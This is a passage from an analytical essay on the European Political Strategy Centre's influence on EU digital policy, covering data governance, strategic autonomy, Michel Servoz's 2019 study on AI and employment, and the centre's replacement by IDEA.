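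The proposals in which the centre went further than the communication are a better test. The measures on data in the 2018 AI strategy do not include the data agency. The Data Act of 2023 fits the centre's view on ownership, as it gave users of connected products a right to obtain the data they generate and pass it to other companies, without making them its owners. The act also lets public bodies demand company data in an emergency, which resembles the centre's suggestion that telecoms companies share anonymised location data to help track epidemics. But the law came six years after the note, and many economists and lawyers had argued against data ownership in the meantime.

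The note also helps trace the origin of the sentence about privacy in the AI strategy. In January 2017 the centre already expected Europe's "competitive edge" in data to come from the confidence that strong data protection creates. That was over a year before it published its note on AI, so it is unlikely to have taken the argument from a draft of the strategy. But the Commission also wrote in January 2017 that strong data protection creates the trust the digital economy needs, so the centre is more likely to be the source of the phrase "competitive edge" than of the idea.

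### Strategic autonomy and digital sovereignty

The centre's July 2019 note *Rethinking Strategic Autonomy in the Digital Age* shifted the focus from Europe's slow use of digital technology to its dependence on foreign suppliers. In digital policy, strategic autonomy is mainly about chips, software, networks and data. People often use "digital sovereignty" or "technological sovereignty" for much the same aim.

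Before writing the note, the centre held a hearing on the subject in the Commission's headquarters on 17 December 2018. The centre explained in its *Report from the High-Level Hearing ‘Strategic Autonomy in the Digital Age’* (2018) that a weaker industrial base had left parts of the European economy too reliant on foreign components. It added that weaknesses in digital technologies could also become a problem for defence, because many of them have both civilian and military uses.

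Mettler and a policy analyst, Lewin Schmitt, put six questions to five experts, who had received them in advance. Each expert had between two and six minutes per question, with an orange card as a warning and a red card at the end. The audience had to stay silent and could ask questions only over refreshments afterwards. The centre published a full transcript, which was more than the summary of outcomes the Commission had promised in 2015 for such events. It also asked the experts to declare any conflicts of interest, but only Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, answered directly. He said he knew of none, and that his think tank took money from companies, governments, foundations and individuals.

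Castro said the most about AI. He described a global race in which the winners would shape the technology, and cited a survey in which 85% of Chinese businesses were using or testing AI, compared with 49% in France and Germany. He thought the GDPR would hold back European companies. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of a Brussels trade-policy think tank, also warned that regulation could reduce the return on investment in AI. Neither accepted the centre's view of privacy as a competitive advantage. The two security practitioners were more positive about the GDPR. Bridget Kenyon of Thales eSecurity had seen companies extend its standards to data that wasn't personal, and Uku Särekanno of Estonia's information system authority praised its large fines for getting executives' attention.

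Lee-Makiyama expected 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, to connect factories and their machinery, so that a spy with the right password could copy an entire industrial operation instead of a single formula. He argued that it was pointless to ask whether a particular supplier was trustworthy, because no company could promise to disobey the law of its own country. China's National Intelligence Law allowed the government to compel Chinese companies to cooperate with its intelligence services.

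Särekanno showed that such dependence is hard to manage even without a hostile government. Estonia had discovered a flaw in the chip on some 800,000 identity cards, and his agency had no direct contract with the company that made the chip. Estonia updated about 500,000 cards and cut off the other 300,000 from electronic services. He concluded that governments should use several technologies side by side and coordinate any blacklisting of suppliers across Europe.

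The experts disagreed about Chinese investment. Castro wanted the EU to do more to stop Chinese firms from buying European technology companies, while Lee-Makiyama said that screening investments had nothing to do with supply chain security, because a foreign buyer could buy the goods instead. But nobody recommended self-sufficiency. Castro rejected a "Made in Europe" policy modelled on China's and, like Lee-Makiyama, preferred supply chains shared among trusted countries.

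Later EU policy went in a similar direction. The Commission issued a recommendation on 5G security in March 2019, after the hearing but before the note, and in January 2020 the EU agreed on common measures, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers. National governments still decide whether to exclude a company, so the arrangement is looser than the coordination Särekanno wanted. In 2020 the Commission also connected autonomy with AI. Its white paper on AI called for infrastructure to support European pools of data for "trustworthy AI", and its industrial strategy made "technological sovereignty" depend on digital infrastructure. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, quotes both documents and found that member states interpreted such terms differently.

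By 2022 the usual phrase was "open strategic autonomy". Miró (2022), in *Responding to the global disorder*, describes it as an attempt to reduce Europe's external dependencies and as part of a wider rethink of the EU's approach to globalisation. The word "open" fits what the experts had said in 2018, although the EU, as a trading bloc, had its own reasons to avoid isolation. Later that year, Arco Escriche (2022), in *How can the European Union achieve digital strategic autonomy?*, still treated digital autonomy as a goal the EU had yet to reach.

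The case for the centre's influence on strategic autonomy is weak, because far more powerful actors were promoting the same idea. According to FEPS's *Progressive pathways to European strategic autonomy* (2023), its main advocates before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine were France and the Commission of Ursula von der Leyen, who succeeded Juncker in December 2019 and had promised to make the EU a stronger geopolitical actor. The centre identified the subject early, but it published its note in the last months of Juncker's term, when the President it advised had little time left to act on it.

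## Reports on work, education, democracy and long-term trends, and the replacement by IDEA

Juncker also asked Michel Servoz to study how AI would affect jobs. Servoz had run the Commission's department for employment and social affairs before becoming Juncker's senior adviser on AI, robotics and the future of labour. In *The Future of Work?*, Servoz (2019) thanked the centre for giving him "a base to work from". When the Commission released the study on 3 May 2019, SwissCore's *EPSC study* treated it as one of the centre's own publications. This was only partly right, because officials in the Commission's digital department helped him with the final text and he took sole responsibility for its views.

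Staff from the private offices of Juncker, three Vice-Presidents and Mariya Gabriel, the Commissioner for digital policy, commented on Servoz's draft. Their comments are unusually direct evidence that people close to decision-making had read a text connected with the centre, although commenting did not commit anyone to its proposals. According to the Lisbon Council's *The Future of Work?*, Servoz spent more than a year on the work and consulted widely. The Lisbon Council, Mettler's former think tank, also hosted his presentation of the study.

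### AI and jobs

Servoz wrote that 90% of jobs, including those of secretaries, waiters and drivers, already required IT skills. He also counted 61 million people in the EU without basic skills, meaning literacy, numeracy and digital skills. SwissCore mentioned only digital skills in its summary. The number of people without digital skills was probably higher than 61 million, because the European Commission had put it at a third of the workforce in its 2018 AI strategy.

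SwissCore also repeated Servoz's conclusion that fears of mass displacement are unfounded, but left out that he was writing about the longer term. In the short term, he expected automation to disrupt labour markets significantly unless governments prepared for it.

Servoz based his long-term optimism on history. Agriculture's share of employment in Europe fell from more than 54% in 1840 to 17.5% in 1960, and the people who left farming found work in factories and later in services. He also cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the personal computer had created 15.8 million more jobs in the United States since 1980 than it had destroyed. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand and therefore the need for labour. Employment rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

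Servoz's example of American bank tellers is weaker than it looks. Banks have installed 400,000 cash machines since the 1980s, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to nearly 600,000. Servoz explained that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch needed 35% fewer tellers, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. But together those figures imply about 7% fewer tellers in cities, so the national increase must have come from somewhere else or from other years.

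Some of his evidence on robots also points the other way. He cited a study of six EU countries by Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, in which each extra robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. Bruegel's *Jobs and robots* (2019) mentions another finding by Georgios Petropoulos, who co-wrote that study, that the parts of Europe with the most robots had lower unemployment than average. Both findings can be true because companies buy robots where industry is already strong, so a region can have low unemployment and still lose some jobs with each new robot.

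Servoz gave a reason why AI might break the historical pattern. As long as a person has to check a machine's proposal and take responsibility for it, the two complement each other. If the machine's decisions prove more accurate and fairer, the employer has less reason to keep the person. Radiologists might gradually lose their standing in this way, while nurses, who deal with the patients, might eventually earn more than radiologists. He considered such a disruption credible in the medium term. He wrote that there would probably be more jobs on balance, but that nobody knew how many, where or when.

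"Unfounded" is therefore stronger than his argument supports. The studies he collected estimated that between 14% and 47% of jobs were at risk of automation, and he thought this wide range undermined their credibility. The range is a good reason to distrust the alarming forecasts, but it does not make the reassuring ones more credible.

More recent evidence fits Servoz's forecast so far. Eurofound, an EU agency, finds that robots are changing job roles rather than eliminating them. Channelwise's *How AI is redrawing the map of work* reports on a study by the credit insurer Coface and a partner, which finds that AI's effect on employment is still largely invisible in aggregate statistics more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. But the study also finds early effects on entry-level roles and growing risks for skilled, cognitive work, whereas Servoz expected low- and medium-skilled workers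 to be hit hardest.

### Retraining in mid-career

Servoz's most important recommendation was to manage the transition between jobs. Following McKinsey, he pointed out that young people had made the earlier move from farms to factories, whereas this time societies would have to retrain people in the middle of their careers. There were few examples of this on a large scale.

Existing training also reached too few of the workers whose jobs were most at risk from automation. According to OECD figures he cited, workers in fully automatable jobs were less than a third as likely to have had training at work in the previous year as workers in jobs that machines could not do. They also spent 29 fewer hours a year on job-related training. Companies mostly trained staff for the tasks they already had, and public employment services usually helped people only after they had lost their jobs.

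He proposed a "mid-career school", which could be a reorganisation of existing courses rather than a building. It would mainly take people who still had jobs. Teachers would first fill gaps in literacy, numeracy and digital skills, and then spend more time on general abilities such as reasoning and problem solving than on any particular trade. Groups of companies would certify what people had learned at work. Universities would shorten their initial degrees and let students return later, an idea he took from a Stanford exercise in which each student gets six years of education to use over a lifetime.

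Servoz favoured general skills because nobody can predict what the new jobs will be. His plan for financing retraining is hard to reconcile with this. With guarantees from national governments, a new fund would borrow on the financial markets and lend to workers for courses in occupations that were short of staff. But a shortage can disappear before the borrower finishes the course, leaving the worker with the debt, and the workers most exposed to automation were mostly in jobs where a loan is hard to repay. Servoz had himself cited a similar warning from the World Economic Forum about placing young people in apprenticeships for jobs that might soon change.

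Servoz cited the American GI Bill of 1944 as an inspiring precedent. Just under eight million veterans of the Second World War used it to study or train, 2.2 million of them at colleges and universities. But the US government paid their tuition and living expenses instead of lending them the money, and most of the veterans were much younger than the workers he had in mind.

### Social protection and control of AI

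Servoz also wanted to separate social protection from the employment contract, because more people were working for themselves or through online platforms. Everyone would have a personal account covering illness, unemployment, pensions and training, and could move some of the credit between these purposes. Platform customers would help pay for the accounts. For example, €1 of a €10 ride would go towards the driver's social protection. New guilds would negotiate fees and working conditions for people without an ordinary employer.

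He recommended a few large AI research hubs, chosen for excellence rather than shared out among the member states. He described this as "putting all eggs in a very limited number of baskets". It would have been hard to persuade governments whose countries got no hub, and he suggested spreading the know-how more widely to compensate.

He was also concerned about democratic rights. He wanted companies to build safeguards into their algorithms to protect freedom of expression and association, and to prevent discrimination and invasions of privacy. He proposed a European board of experts and stakeholders that would look out for misuse of AI and suggest remedies in an annual report to the Commission. He modelled it on the board that the EU created after the financial crisis to monitor risks in the financial sector.

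Where Servoz's study agrees with EU policy, the Commission had often taken the same position earlier. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps people who lose their jobs when large companies close or move abroad. Servoz urged the Commission to extend it to job losses caused by automation. The Commission had announced that intention in its AI strategy the year before. He also called for a charter of principles for AI, but the Commission's expert group had published its ethics guidelines a month before his study came out. His proposals for the mid-career school and the risk board were more distinctive, and neither was in the 2018 strategy. He made them when Juncker's term had only seven months left.

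### The centre's own papers on work

In a strategic note of June 2016, the European Political Strategy Centre (2016) observed that most European workers still held permanent contracts, but argued that digital technology was changing how companies were organised. It also thought that an uncertain economic recovery and constant innovation were putting businesses under pressure.

At Bruegel's annual meeting in September 2019, Mettler named the European Pillar of Social Rights as the EU's response to this problem. By Bruegel's account, she and Juncker had seen an urgent need for action early in her time at the Commission, because automation threatened to divide the labour market further. The Pillar is a set of principles that are not legally binding. One gives workers a right to adequate social protection whatever the type or length of their employment, and extends it to the self-employed under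 comparable conditions. Until then, mainly people with permanent contracts had received full protection. Mettler may well have advised Juncker on the Pillar, but Bruegel's account does not connect it with the 2016 note or any other paper from the centre.

In 2018 the centre returned to the subject in *Global Trends to 2030: The Future of Work and Workplaces*, a paper for the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), the EU institutions' joint project on long-term trends. Servoz drew on the paper for a case study of "workforce analytics", the use of AI to screen and monitor employees. The worry was that these systems would give employers more power over their staff and repeat biases that decades of anti-discrimination laws were meant to remove. Amazon, for instance, had obtained patents for a wristband that could track its workers' movements in real time.

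Servoz also gave a more favourable example. IBM was using AI to find suitable training for underperforming staff, as part of a scheme that also helped people move to other jobs. As a result, 3,500 of its 80,000 employees in Europe had improved their performance, and IBM saved about $450 million in redundancy costs. The example shows why a company might want such a system, but it doesn't address the centre's concern, because IBM still decided who was underperforming.

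The paper influenced at least Servoz, who cited it for a concrete case of harmful monitoring and went on to propose a board to watch for bias and discrimination. But he was working from the centre's offices at the time, so the citation is better evidence of exchange between colleagues than of influence on the rest of the Commission.

### The two reports promised in 2018

In its AI strategy, the European Commission promised a foresight report on AI in education and an expert report on AI's effects on the labour market, both planned for 2018.

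The education report was almost certainly *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning, Teaching, and Education* by Tuomi (2018), published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in November. Job Market Monitor's *The Future of Work* (2019) quotes a passage that describes it as a "policy foresight report" and predicts very fast technological change. The French journal Futuribles presented it as a contribution to the Commission's Digital Education Action Plan and did not mention the AI strategy. But the strategy refers to the same plan as a way of exploring AI's impact on education, so the report could easily have served both the plan and the strategy.

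The promised labour-market report could be either Servoz's study or the report of an expert group. The Commission set up the group in May 2018, a month after the strategy, with experts from universities, civil society and industry, to study the digital transformation of labour markets. The European Commission's *Final report of the High-Level Expert Group* (2019) records that the group delivered its recommendations on 8 April 2019, less than four weeks before Servoz's study appeared. Servoz's study is closer to the promised subject, because he wrote specifically about AI, while the group covered digital technology in general. But the group's report is the likelier match, because the Commission had promised an expert report and created the group just after making that promise. The group's report came out more than three months late.

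The group and Servoz gave similar advice. The group wanted each worker to have a personal learning account for digital skills, which they would keep when they changed jobs. It also recommended portable social benefits and suggested "underemployment insurance" for people whose platform income rises and falls. Any later EU policy along these lines could have come from either report, or from the many people both had consulted.

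The group disagreed with the centre, which in its 2017 note on the data economy had preferred wider access to data over new property rights. The group suggested treating data as capital, labour or intellectual property, so that workers and consumers would get a share of the value companies make from it.

### From the EPSC to IDEA

Ursula von der Leyen became President in December 2019 and, like her predecessors, rebuilt the advisory service, turning the EPSC into IDEA ("Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action"). According to the European Commission's *Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action*, IDEA reports directly to the President, as the EPSC did. Its staff supply ideas for her core priorities, discuss policy alternatives with think tanks and researchers, and help turn the results into "concrete and bold action" by offering options and examples of good practice.

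Much of this was already in the EPSC's mandate, and the bigger change is in the subjects IDEA covers. "Digital, technology and innovation" is one of its six areas of work, alongside geopolitics, the Green Deal, the social market economy, the future of the EU and its institutions, and competitiveness. IDEA's advisers therefore have a standing reason to work on AI, which the EPSC's advisers did not have when they wrote their note in 2018.

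IDEA is still responsible for foresight. The Commission lists it with data and policy output as something IDEA provides for the President's priorities, so long-term work has to serve her current programme. IDEA's formal publishing role is narrower than the EPSC's. The mandate includes seminars and the dissemination of findings and proposals, but no regular series like the EPSC's strategic notes, so outsiders will probably find IDEA's influence harder to trace.

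Commission managers, including those at IDEA, now publish minutes of all their meetings with interest representatives. Such minutes would have helped Corporate Europe Observatory when it looked into Mettler's meetings in 2015.
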